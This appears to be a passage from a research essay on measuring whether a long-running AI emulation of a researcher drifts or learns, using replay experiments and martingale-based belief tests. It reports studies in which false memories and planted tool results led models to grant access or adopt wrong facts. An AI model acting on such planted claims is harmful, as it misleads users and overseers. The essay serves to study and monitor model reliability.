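A fall of 0.45 is large but not extraordinary for a researcher facing strong contrary results, so its size doesn't show whether the simulated Kolb learned or drifted. The laboratory can test this in a way that is impossible with a human researcher, by returning to the snapshot from the first day and starting new runs from it, some with the evidence but not the six months of work, and some with the work but not the evidence. If the evidence alone lowers the confidence of these *fresh copies*, the emulation had a reason to lower its own. If unrelated work lowers it too, the emulation would probably have lost some confidence whatever the experiments had shown.

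### Four conditions

The laboratory starts a group of fresh copies, perhaps 20, in each of four conditions:

- *Nothing added.* The copies answer the questions straight away.
- *Evidence only.* The copies read the evidence package, in the order in which its items reached the emulation.
- *History only.* The copies receive a record of work as long as the real run, with nothing in it that bears on Kolb's method.
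- *Both.* The copies receive the history with each piece of evidence at the point where it arrived.

Every copy is then asked, in exactly the same words, for the probability that the method will work. Six months of text will not fit into a model's input, so the copies read it in portions and keep notes, using the same note-taking system as the emulation. In the evidence-only condition, they must write their own notes because the emulation's notes contain its commentary.

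Using an existing transcript as the history takes much less time than having the copies do months of other work. A transcript can be enough to carry drift over, as Menon and colleagues found when newer models took over from an older one. A record of the emulation's work on an unrelated project is better than a transcript of the real run with everything relevant cut out, because hints about the method may be scattered through hundreds of the real run's bug reports and messages.

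Suppose that the average answers are as follows.

| | Without the evidence | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the history** | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **With the history** | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The evidence alone lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50, a fall of 0.30. The history alone lowers it to 0.70, a fall of 0.10. Together they lower it by 0.45, and the 0.05 beyond the sum of their separate effects is the *interaction*. The evidence therefore accounts for two-thirds of the fall, and history that gave Kolb no reason to change her mind accounts for a little over a fifth.

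The interaction is harder to interpret. It could mean that the history made the emulation too easy to persuade, or that experience helped it understand the results. Here it may mean neither, because the size of an interaction depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or odds. In the copies without the history, the evidence divided the odds that the method works by four, from 4:1 to 1:1. If the copies with the history gave the evidence the same weight, their odds would fall from 7:3 to 7:12, a probability of 0.37. They ended at 0.35, so only a difference of 0.02 is left to explain.

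The interaction could also be due to chance. If single copies in each condition vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 20 copies has a standard error of 0.10/√20, or 0.022. The effect of the history is the difference between two such averages and has a standard error of 0.032, so an effect of 0.10 is fairly clear. The interaction combines four averages and has a standard error of 0.045, which is nearly as large as the interaction. Halving that error would take 80 copies per condition.

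The copies given both also provide a check on the replay. They should end near 0.35, as the emulation did in the real run. If they stop at 0.55, the replay has left out something that changed the emulation, such as further training or an unlogged influence, and the estimate of how much each factor contributed to the fall is unreliable.

Even a successful replay shows only how the emulation would have responded as it was on the first day. If the same evidence would have taken the real Kolb to 0.55, the fresh copies overreacted by 0.05. Of the emulation's final distance of 0.20 from her, 0.05 then comes from how the laboratory's copy weighed evidence from the start, and 0.15 comes from the history and the interaction. The replay can reveal the 0.15, but the laboratory has to compare the copies with Kolb herself to find the 0.05.

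### Whose response is it?

The fresh copies might respond to the evidence as the underlying model would, taking only their starting point from Kolb. The laboratory can check this by giving the same package to the default persona and to an emulation of another researcher. Suppose that researcher is Jonas Weir, also invented, who thinks that tests with planted deception reveal little about deception that arises naturally.

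| Reader of the package | Before | After | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies of Kolb | 0.80 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Default persona | 0.40 | 0.14 | 4.0 |
| Emulation of Weir | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.7 |

Changes in odds are a better comparison than changes in probability because the readers start with different probabilities. The probability fell by 0.26 for the default persona and by 0.30 for Kolb's copies, but both gave the evidence exactly the same weight. The simulated Weir discounted the evidence, as the real Weir presumably would, so the underlying model can simulate people who weigh evidence differently.

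Kolb's emulation may therefore have her opinions without her judgment. But Kolb herself might also weigh these results just as the default persona does. Strong evidence should move most competent readers by similar amounts, so a shared response is no sign of drift. A better test would use evidence that Kolb is known to respond to unusually. She has a weakness for elegant theories, so a paper with an elegant theory and poor data should move her copies more than it moves the default persona.

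The default-persona control also helps explain the effect of the history. Without the evidence, the history moved Kolb's copies from 0.80 to 0.70, towards the default persona's 0.40. With the evidence, it moved them from 0.50 to 0.35, towards the default persona's 0.14. Drift towards the default persona would produce both shifts.

A simulated person can start with the correct beliefs and still respond incorrectly. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gave each simulated participant the starting belief of a real one. The wording of a topic had no significant effect on how much the real people changed their minds, but it did affect the simulated people on some topics. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.6's average change was −0.50 under one wording and −0.13 under the other, while the human averages were −0.43 and −0.36. The laboratory should therefore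 ask the question about Kolb's method in both a positive and a negative form.

### Giving a model only the findings

Nobody seems to have run all four conditions on an emulation of a real researcher. Geng and colleagues compared answers before and after a task, so their comparison doesn't separate the effects of evidence from those of history. Other studies have tried parts of the design.

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) come closest to the evidence-only condition in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. They used AutoDiscovery, a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them by writing and running code. For each hypothesis, they prompted GPT-5-mini for its belief with no earlier findings, with findings from earlier in the run, and after the hypothesis's own test. They called the test result a surprise if it moved the belief by at least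 0.3.

With no earlier findings, an average of 85.1 out of 200 hypotheses produced a surprise. Showing the model the 25 earlier findings most similar to the hypothesis reduced that average by 31.8. Findings alone, without the rest of the run, had therefore often moved the model close to the view it would reach after the test. The reduction was 28.2 when the model saw all the earlier findings, and 23.5 with a commercial memory system called Mem0. The model's response to the evidence therefore depends on how the laboratory selects and presents it.

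Agarwal and colleagues showed human experts five similar earlier findings for each of 50 hypotheses. The experts changed their beliefs in 48% of cases in neuroscience and 52% in social science. So a fresh copy that keeps many of its beliefs after reading related evidence may be behaving normally.

### Sessions with and without evidence

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) compares how models respond with and without evidence. It uses 2,400 series of conversations about health, politics, personal values and products, each with 10 to 50 sessions. In *evidence sessions*, the user gets new information and changes her mind. In *no-evidence sessions*, she learns nothing new, but the model has an opportunity to nudge her. After each session, the model estimates the user's beliefs on scales from −1 to 1, and human annotators supply the correct values.

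The *Evidence Sensitivity Index* is

ESI = (1/|Sₑ|) Σ 1[‖b̂ₜ − b̂ₜ₋₁‖ > 0.15] − (1/|S_d|) Σ 1[‖b̂ₜ − b̂ₜ₋₁‖ > 0.15],

where b̂ₜ is the model's estimate after session t. The left-hand sum runs over the evidence sessions Sₑ, and the other over the no-evidence sessions S_d. The bracket counts 1 if the estimate has moved by more than 0.15 and 0 if it has not. A model whose estimate moves in 80% of evidence sessions and 30% of no-evidence sessions scores 0.50.

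*Belief Revision Accuracy* is 1 minus the model's error divided by the user's real change, averaged over the evidence sessions. If the user moves by 0.40 and the model misses her new position by 0.10, the model scores 0.75. The *Drift Coherence Score* is meant to be high when a model keeps its estimate steady in the no-evidence sessions. These are the results for models that could retrieve five earlier sessions.

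| Model | Belief Revision Accuracy | Drift Coherence Score | Evidence Sensitivity Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Every model's estimates moved more often with evidence than without it. This contradicts the paper's closing claim that current models respond more to conversational pressure than to facts.

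Myakala and colleagues also report a trade-off, with models that are better at following real changes of mind being worse at resisting drift. The table shows this trade-off only among the top three models. Among the other four, the two scores rise together.

The trade-off also depends on a doubtful formula. As printed, the Drift Coherence Score is

DCS = 1 − average of [(b̂ₜ − b̂ₜ₋₁) · (bₜ − bₜ₋₁)] / [‖b̂ₜ − b̂ₜ₋₁‖ ‖bₜ − bₜ₋₁‖ + ε],

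where bₜ is the user's true belief, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the average runs over the no-evidence sessions. In those sessions the true belief should not move. But if bₜ − bₜ₋₁ is zero, the numerator is zero and the score is 1, however far the model's estimate has moved. The published scores are well below 1, so either the true beliefs did move in some of these sessions or the team calculated something else. If the beliefs moved slightly, a model that followed them exactly would score about 0, the worst result in the stated range. The sycophancy experiments by Shapira and colleagues are better evidence that resistance to influence and openness to evidence are linked.

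The Evidence Sensitivity Index does not have this fault, but it ignores the direction of a change, so a model that raised its estimate when the evidence should have lowered it would still get credit. The threshold also hides small effects. In Kolb's case, the history's effect of 0.10 would count as no change, so the laboratory should also report the average size of each effect.

*BeliefShift* is quite different from a test of a simulated researcher. The models it tests date from around 2024, and it measures how well they track a user's beliefs rather than whether their own beliefs change for good reasons. The models can read what the user has said, whereas an emulation has to infer a view that Kolb has never stated. A language model wrote 60% of the conversations and annotators wrote the rest, so none of them shows a real user changing her mind.

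### History without evidence

*ContextEcho* comes closest to the history-only condition. Its team collected 57 long sessions of real work with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied each session at several points, asked the copy questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy. As a control, they asked the model the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and pattern of turns.

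A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the model's usual assistant manner. Denying any preferences would score high, and enthusiastically choosing Python would score low. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after real work.

The team compared 23 models using one session of 1,242 turns and measured most of them at 12 points. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 models and ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, which the team measured at only one point. Models from the same company differed almost as much. On questions with a factual answer, such as 7 times 8, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no gap.

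When a session becomes too long, an agent usually *compacts* its context by replacing older material with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by only −0.03, within the margin the team had set in advance for no meaningful effect. The laboratory therefore cannot rely on routine summaries to correct its emulation's drift away from Kolb.

Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the true session did, differing by less than 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 3. Meaningless filler text did not have this effect. These results support using the emulation's work on another project for the history-only condition, and suggest that filler alone would underestimate drift. Filler is still worth adding as a fifth condition, because it separates the effect of length from that of real work.

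The gap was also present at the earliest checkpoint and later shrank slightly. If an emulation behaves the same way, a short history may reveal much of the drift, and the laboratory could run a short version of the test in the first week.

These results concern manner rather than opinions, and the movement was away from the default persona rather than towards it. In the 23-model comparison, most models were also reading another model's work. The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 among five judges. Newer models vary as much as older ones. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. A laboratory should measure the effect of history again whenever it changes the underlying model.

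### When the emulation writes its own evidence

Replaying the evidence can make drift look like learning if the evidence package includes the emulation's own guesses. Suppose that in month two the emulation remarks that the detector "may only be picking up long answers". Its memory system stores this as "the detector picks up long answers". In month four a search returns the note, and the emulation cites it in a report as a known weakness. By month six the log contains several apparent findings against the method, although nobody has tested the guess. Fresh copies that read the log will lose confidence in the method, and the laboratory will attribute the loss to evidence.

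In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) showed how memory systems can do this. In every trial, two commercial products, Mem0 and LangMem, took a tentative remark that a user named Alice had been promoted and stored it as a definite statement. A simple store that kept the original words never did. Kwon then gave five models a false memory about Alice and asked them to decide on her requests for access. When the memory described her as an administrator without hedging, each model approved 81% of the requests. When it described her as "probably" one, they approved between 0% and 40%.

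Labeling the memory as unverified helped only partly. Models told to distrust the memory referred every decision to someone else, even when the memory was correct. Three models that could also consult a reliable directory made the right decision every time. The tasks were artificial and most of the models were old, but the results suggest keeping the original wording and checking important claims against a second source.

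The format of a claim can also affect whether a model adopts it. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an item and planted a wrong code in the conversation. The model never adopted the code when it appeared as one of the model's own earlier statements. When the same code appeared as a search result, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the experiment four days later.

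However, a model can also adopt a claim that doesn't come from a search. When Bronder announced the records in advance and put them in the final message, the model adopted the wrong code in 60 of 60 trials from ordinary text and in 57 of 60 from a search result. The replay should therefore present each item in the format the emulation received, since changing the format could itself change the answer. In another run, the model could check the code with a reliable tool, and it did so and answered correctly in all 144 trials.

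Repetition makes the problem worse. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrases of one document often persuaded models almost as much as separate documents did. Five summaries of one guess may therefore affect a fresh copy almost as much as five findings. Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran a small study of 12-turn conversations with nine invented personas (*Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*). They found that regular grounding prompts reduced a model's endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, but detected no difference between these prompts and a single safety instruction.

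The best protection is to store evidence, interpretations and beliefs as different kinds of object from the start, as *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes, so that an agent can trace a claim to its support. If the log is already mixed, the laboratory can adapt the prompts in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which have a model check whether the evidence supports each claim in a record, and then whether it supports the connections between them. Checking the connections separately is useful because raw results might show that the detector failed and that the answers were long without showing that one caused the other.

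The laboratory should then replay both the original package and a cleaned one that contains only papers, raw results and other people's arguments, with duplicates removed. If fresh copies end at 0.50 with the original package and 0.62 with the cleaned one, 0.12 of the apparent effect of the evidence came from the emulation's own claims, and the laboratory should count that part as history. Removing the emulation's sound inferences does little harm, because a fresh copy can draw them again from the raw results.

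### When the emulation chooses the evidence

The replay also cannot show whether Kolb would have gathered the same evidence. If a drifted emulation ran the experiments most likely to make her method fail, fresh copies that read the results will have good reason to lose confidence in it.

The log records who chose each item, so the laboratory can replay the items assigned by people separately from those the emulation picked. Suppose the assigned items alone take fresh copies from 0.80 to 0.60. The further fall to 0.50 then depends on the emulation's choices. This does not yet show drift, because Kolb might have made the same choices. To check, the laboratory can give fresh copies the papers and experiments that were available at each important decision and ask what they would do next. It can ask Kolb the same question about a few of those decisions.

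This remedy is incomplete because most copies may choose an experiment that nobody ran. There would then be no result to show them, and the laboratory would have to either run the experiment or stop there. Each choice also affects the next one, so after several different choices the copies would be following a different course of research.

### When the order matters

The order in which a language model sees evidence can change its conclusion, which would not happen with an ideal Bayesian. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model could end in different states after the same observations, while a conventional statistical model always ended in the same one. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* gave models balanced evidence and found that they kept more of their original belief when the evidence supporting it came first. Order also mattered in role-play. In *Ask WhAI* (2025),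 a simulated paediatrician stated different beliefs depending on the order in which it had met other specialists.

People are sensitive to the order of evidence too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites work by Hogarth and Einhorn, who found that people may give too much weight to either early or late evidence. The main replay should therefore keep the original order, because it is meant to test how Kolb would have responded to the same experience.

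The laboratory can then repeat the evidence-only condition with the items in several random orders, keeping items together if they make no sense apart. If the averages range from 0.44 to 0.57, an interaction of 0.05 is too small to take seriously. A range from 0.30 to 0.75 would mean the package supports no definite conclusion in this emulation.

### When fresh copies ignore the evidence

If the fresh copies stay near 0.80 after reading the package, the evidence may be weak and the emulation's fall mostly drift, or the underlying model may be bad at revising its beliefs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined records of research agents at work. The agents gathered a result and then ignored it in 68% of the records, and never updated a belief in 71%. A model labelled the records, so these figures are approximate.

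The laboratory can test the copies with a reversed package, in which the experiments are the same but the method succeeds. Kolb's copies should move above 0.80. If both packages lower the copies' confidence, the copies are probably responding to the subject or the tone rather than the results. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) made a similar change to biological data and found that only 61% of runs followed the reversed evidence. In 30% of runs, the agent kept its original answer, usually without mentioning any conflict.

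Asking each copy for a new probability after each item of evidence may also help. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that simply planned its work used none of its steps to update beliefs. The paper's protocol made the agent tie each change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. If the laboratory uses such a protocol, it should question the copies at matching points in all four conditions, because the questions may change the answers.

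### What a package leaves out

A researcher who spends months with a method learns things she never writes down, such as which strange results are usually bugs, and the evidence package may not convey them. The replay would then misclassify some genuine learning as an effect of history or interaction, and the emulation would seem to have drifted more than it has.

The loss is greatest when the package contains summaries. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a programming agent that decides which function is causing a fault, then keeps the conclusion but loses the observations behind it. If a later test contradicts the conclusion, the agent cannot check whether the observations had another explanation. Fresh copies should therefore be able to search the raw outputs, including those from failed attempts. Letting some copies repeat a few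 important experiments would give them part of the missing experience. If those copies end at 0.42 and copies that only read the results end at 0.50, the difference probably comes from something the first group learned by running the experiments that the package didn't convey.

If an emulation's weights stayed fixed, all its experience arrived as text or other recorded input, so in principle the full record contains everything it learned. But an insight gained through months of debugging may appear only in the emulation's own commentary. Removing that commentary could remove the insight, and a fresh copy that reads it could drift in the same way. For changes that depend on this kind of experience, the laboratory can give only a range, bounded by the results with and without the commentary.

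## Statistical tests on a series of stated beliefs

Replaying the evidence takes dozens of new runs. A check that needs no new runs uses the probabilities the laboratory already collected from side copies during the original run. It relies only on how a rational agent's beliefs can move over time, so it requires neither the evidence nor the correct answer.

### Why a rational agent cannot predict its own next revision

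If Kolb expected to be less confident in her method next week, she would have a reason to be less confident today. A rational agent may be sure that it will soon change its mind, but it cannot know in which direction. Mathematicians call such a series a *martingale*, meaning that at every point the average of the possible next values equals the present value. The beliefs of a person who always obeys Reflection, van Fraassen's principle about deferring to later opinions, form a martingale.

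A rise and a fall in confidence don't have to be equally likely. Suppose Kolb's confidence is 0.80 and her next experiment will move it to either 0.90 or 0.50. For her expected confidence afterward to equal 0.80, the rise must have a probability of 0.75 and the fall a probability of 0.25. A single fall to 0.50 would be rational. But if, over many experiments like this, her confidence fell half the time, either it would be too high beforehand or she would be overreacting to bad results.

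Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this property into a test with two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a belief:

m = Σₜ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)².

Uncertainty at any moment is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.50 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. *Uncertainty reduction* is the fall in this number from the start of the series to the end:

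r = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T).

For a rational agent, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, whatever kind of evidence arrives. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Write p for the present belief and p′ for the next one. The movement in this step minus the reduction is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The agent knows p, so the first factor is fixed. The second factor is zero on average because the possible values of p′ average to p. The product is therefore zero on average, and so is the sum of these products over any number of steps.

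Kolb's experiment gives the same result. Expected movement is 0.75 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.30², or 0.03. Her uncertainty starts at 0.16 and will be 0.09 if her belief rises to 0.90 or 0.25 if it falls to 0.50. Weighted by the same probabilities, these average 0.13, so the expected reduction is also 0.03.

The test has to square the changes in belief. A rational agent who receives many tiny pieces of evidence can accumulate a very large total of absolute changes, so that total doesn't indicate whether the agent is rational.

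### Two series of beliefs

The *excess movement* of a series is its movement minus its uncertainty reduction. The table gives it for two series that an emulation of Kolb might produce over six monthly checks.

| | Stated probabilities | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Swings | 0.80, 0.50, 0.75, 0.45, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.345 | −0.09 | 0.435 |

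In the steady fall, the emulation changes its mind a great deal but also becomes fairly sure that the method will fail, so its belief moves about as much as the gain in certainty justifies. In the swings, its belief moves more than three times as much, and it ends less certain than it began.

Augenblick and Rabin describe errors that produce such patterns with a simple formula. A rational agent multiplies its prior odds by the strength of the new evidence. An agent with a bias instead computes

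new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β,

where α and β are 1 for a rational agent. If β is above 1, the agent overreacts to evidence, and if it is below 1, the agent underreacts. If α is below 1, the agent gives too little weight to what it already believed. Overreaction and neglect of earlier beliefs generally produce too much movement, while underreaction and stubborn attachment to earlier beliefs produce too little.

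Neglect of earlier beliefs matters especially for an emulation, because early results may drop out of its input. In a simulation with 20 pieces of evidence followed by the answer, even slight neglect (α = 0.95) produced 14% too much movement, and α = 0.75 produced 144% too much. Overreaction had a milder effect, with β = 1.25 producing 27% too much.

### How much data the test requires

A large excess of movement in one series is weak evidence, because a rational agent can have an unusual run of results. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement is too much for a single belief. For a rational agent, expected movement over a series that runs until the answer is known equals the starting uncertainty, which is 0.25 for a belief that starts at 0.50. Since movement can't be negative, an average of 0.25 means it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. A stricter argument lowers this cut-off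 to 2.69, and a further proof lowers it to 2.065. Based on numerical work, Augenblick and Rabin believe the true value is nearer 1.31.

For a belief that starts at 0.80, the same two formulas give cut-offs of 3.2 and 2.18. The swings have a movement of only 0.345, so the laboratory would need several years of similar swings to reject rationality from this one belief. There is no cut-off for too little movement, since a rational agent's belief can move very little in a single series.

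The practical test pools many beliefs. The laboratory takes every step of every series, calculates its movement minus its reduction, and checks whether the average x̄ differs from zero. With n steps and a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is

Z = √n · x̄ / s,

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. This relies on a normal approximation that fails if the beliefs have hardly moved, however many steps there are. Augenblick and Rabin therefore suggest using the test only when movement across all the series adds up to at least 3. They chose this number from simulations of more than 300,000 mixtures of rational belief changes. With a total of 3, the test wrongly rejected rationality less than 10% of the time in 97% of the mixtures.

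The number of beliefs needed depends on how much they move. If every claim starts at 0.80 and is eventually settled, each is expected to contribute 0.16, so 19 claims are enough. But most claims in a six-month research run won't be settled. If each moves as much as in the steady fall, the laboratory needs 30. If each changes by only 0.05 a month, it contributes 0.0125 over five changes, and the laboratory needs 240. So a list of 50 to 200 claims is adequate only if many of them move substantially.

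A total movement of 3 is enough to make the test valid, but not to make it powerful. Suppose the laboratory tracks 100 claims over five changes each, with an average movement of 0.012 per step, an average reduction in uncertainty of 0.010, and a standard deviation of 0.05 for the difference between them. Total movement is 6, which is 20% more than the total reduction in uncertainty, but Z is only √500 × 0.002/0.05, or 0.9. Detecting an excess of that size would take about 2,400 steps.

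Even this assumes the claims are independent. If one failed experiment lowers the emulation's confidence in 30 related claims, those 30 changes are closer to one observation than to 30. The laboratory should group related claims when it calculates the standard error, as Augenblick and Rabin do with forecasts about the same event.

Some claims are not yes-or-no but concern a quantity, such as the share of deceptive answers the method will catch. For these, the laboratory has to record both the emulation's best estimate and its uncertainty. A rational agent's best estimate can jump back and forth many times if very large or very small values are possible, so estimates alone cannot show an error.

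### A slow slide goes almost unnoticed

Gradual drift may produce little excess movement. Suppose an emulation's stated probability falls from 0.70 to 0.30 in twenty steps of 0.02. Movement is 20 × 0.02², or 0.008. Uncertainty is 0.21 at both ends, so the reduction is zero and the excess is only 0.008.

This follows from the formula for a single step, (2p − 1)(p − p′), which is positive when a belief moves towards 0.50 and negative when it moves away. The slide from 0.70 to 0.50 adds to the excess, and the slide from 0.50 to 0.30 removes nearly all of it. A step that starts at exactly 0.50 contributes nothing, so the test would pass an agent that went from 0.50 to 0.75 on every claim it considered.

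Longer intervals between checks make the slide easier to detect. The test is valid for any selection of dates, and using only the first and last beliefs gives a movement of 0.40², or 0.16. For a rational agent, movement should on average be the same whether it is calculated from every step or only from the endpoints. Here the endpoints give a figure 20 times larger than the full series does, which means that nearly all the steps go in the same direction.

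A single steady fall in confidence could still be rational. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises a rational observer's confidence that he will win, and a gaffe would eliminate it at once. Similarly, if a good research method should sooner or later produce a clear success, each week without one is slight evidence against the method. A rational agent whose confidence in the method is 0.70, and would jump to 1 after a success, has a 43% chance of falling to 0.30, since 0.43 × 0.30 + 0.57 × 1 is 0.70. But the probability that ten independent claims of this kind would all fall this way is about 1 in 4,600.

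### Testing for movement towards the default persona

Augenblick and Rabin mention in a footnote that one can replace 0.50 with any other fixed point and test for movement towards that. If an emulation drifts towards the default persona, the natural choice is the default persona's own opinion on each claim, d. The test adds up

F = Σₜ 2(pₜ − d)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁) = m + (p₀ − d)² − (p_T − d)².

F is movement plus the decrease in squared distance between the stated belief and the default persona's opinion, d. Its expected value is zero for a rational agent, for the same reason as before. When d is 0.50, F equals the excess movement. If d is 0.30, the slide from 0.70 to 0.30 has an F of 0.008 + 0.16 = 0.168, which is 21 times its excess movement.

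A single value of F is no stronger evidence than a single slide, so the laboratory should again pool many claims. It should choose them so that the default persona is more optimistic than Kolb about roughly half and more pessimistic about the rest. If the default persona were more pessimistic about all of them, an emulation that had only become gloomier would seem to be turning into the default persona.

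F also rises when beliefs merely swing. With a default opinion of 0.40, the swings have an F of 0.495, but nearly all of that is the excess movement of 0.435. To separate a pull towards the default from a general pull towards 0.50, the laboratory can estimate both in one regression over all claims and steps:

pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = a + b(d − pₜ) + c(0.50 − pₜ) + error.

If b is 0.10, the emulation moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward the default persona's opinion at each step, beyond any general tendency to hedge. The regression works only if the default persona has definite opinions on many of the claims. Where the default persona answers 0.50, a pull toward its opinion is the same as a pull toward hedging.

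The laboratory must also decide what the default persona's opinion is. Asking the underlying model once, with no persona, may not be enough, because its answer may change over a long run. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, two copies of the same model debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Replies from different models began in a shared region of an embedding space, then separated as each model settled into its own region. The same happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing sides.

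When different models debated each other, each tended to move towards its partner's region, though Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly and GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved. The paper also cites studies in which debating agents tended to conform to the underlying model's social biases, whatever position they had been assigned. These experiments concern debates between models, and the embeddings mix style with opinion, so they don't show where a research emulation's probabilities will settle. But they are a reason to let the default persona work for a while before asking for its opinions. If the emulation spends months working with another model, its partner's opinions are worth testing as a second fixed point.

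### When the evidence points the same way

The default persona's opinion may be right. If Kolb was too optimistic about her method and the default persona wasn't, good evidence will move a faithful emulation of her towards that opinion.

This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because the martingale property concerns what the agent itself expects. An outsider who knows that the agent started too high can still predict a fall. Brown and Chan (2025) note in *How Much Can I Make?* that wrong starting beliefs can therefore break the property even in someone who updates perfectly. A positive F thus has two possible causes, and the laboratory needs a way to distinguish them.

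One option is to test only the steps in which the log records no evidence about the claim. If the emulation spent a month debugging code and moved towards the default persona's opinion of deception detectors, evidence cannot explain the change. The emulation might have thought of a new argument, but the direction of such changes should still be unpredictable, so repeated movement towards the default across many of these steps would be suspicious.

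Models' answers shift predictably even without new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had the small model Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five independent answers from the model removed most of the shift. Repeated questions in one conversation can therefore create the movement that the laboratory is trying to measure, which is another reason to put the questions to separate side copies.

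There may be too few steps without evidence, or drift may happen mainly while the emulation reads. An alternative is to give the default persona the same evidence and compare the emulation's opinion with the default persona's updated one. In the replay example, the default persona's probability that the method worked fell from 0.40 to 0.14 after it read the evidence package. The emulation's odds were six times the default persona's at the start, and the ratio would still be six if both had given the evidence the same weight. But the emulation ended at 0.35, which makes its odds only about 3.3 times the default persona's. It therefore moved closer to the default persona than the evidence explains.

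As in the replay, odds are the right measure, because strong evidence brings any two readers' probabilities together near 0 or 1.

This comparison can still mislead if the underlying model's training data included a paper that Kolb had not read at the date of the snapshot. The default persona's 0.40 already takes the paper into account, so rereading it changes that figure little. The emulation's figure falls for a good reason, so the gap closes without any drift. The laboratory can look for evidence that changes the emulation's figure but not the default persona's, and check whether it could have been in the training data. Kolb may also weigh evidence differently from the default persona, in which case the gap between a faithful copy and the default persona should not stay constant.

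### Entrenchment and overreaction in language models

Tests of this kind on language models have found errors in opposite directions.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's belief changes as it reasons. The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4 on questions about future events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. A judge model read the reasoning and estimated the model's belief, from 0 to 1, at the start and end of a step.

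The *Martingale Score* is the slope M in the regression

b_after − b_before = M · b_before + constant + error.

For a rational agent, M should be zero, because the present belief should not predict the next change. If M is 0.10, the average change in a belief that starts at 0.80 will be 0.05 higher than in one that starts at 0.30. He and colleagues call this pattern *entrenchment*.

When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction. It averaged 0.103 for contested opinions, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.037 for forecasts. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average M, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasts, 12 of 18 scores were slightly negative and none was clearly different from zero.

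In forecasting, combinations with scores further from zero also gave less accurate predictions, but the team could not show the same pattern for paper decisions. Some of the entrenchment may have a less worrying explanation. A model may begin with cautious phrases and state its conclusion firmly at the end, and the judge could read this as growing confidence even if the model had been leaning that way throughout.

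Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested a situation closer to an emulation's work. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the best protein, molecule or reaction conditions from a long list of combinations. They chose a small batch of experiments, received real measurements from existing datasets, and chose again, up to ten times. The team varied how much the models could use prior knowledge. One prompt used the real chemical names, another replaced most of them with generic labels, and a third disguised the task as a choice among things like cars, animals and trees.

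A judge model read the reasoning and estimated the probability that each ingredient or setting belonged to the best combination. The team also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose. Both methods showed that the models overreacted to new data, with positive excess movement and a negative Martingale Score at every step and with every prompt. Beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones.

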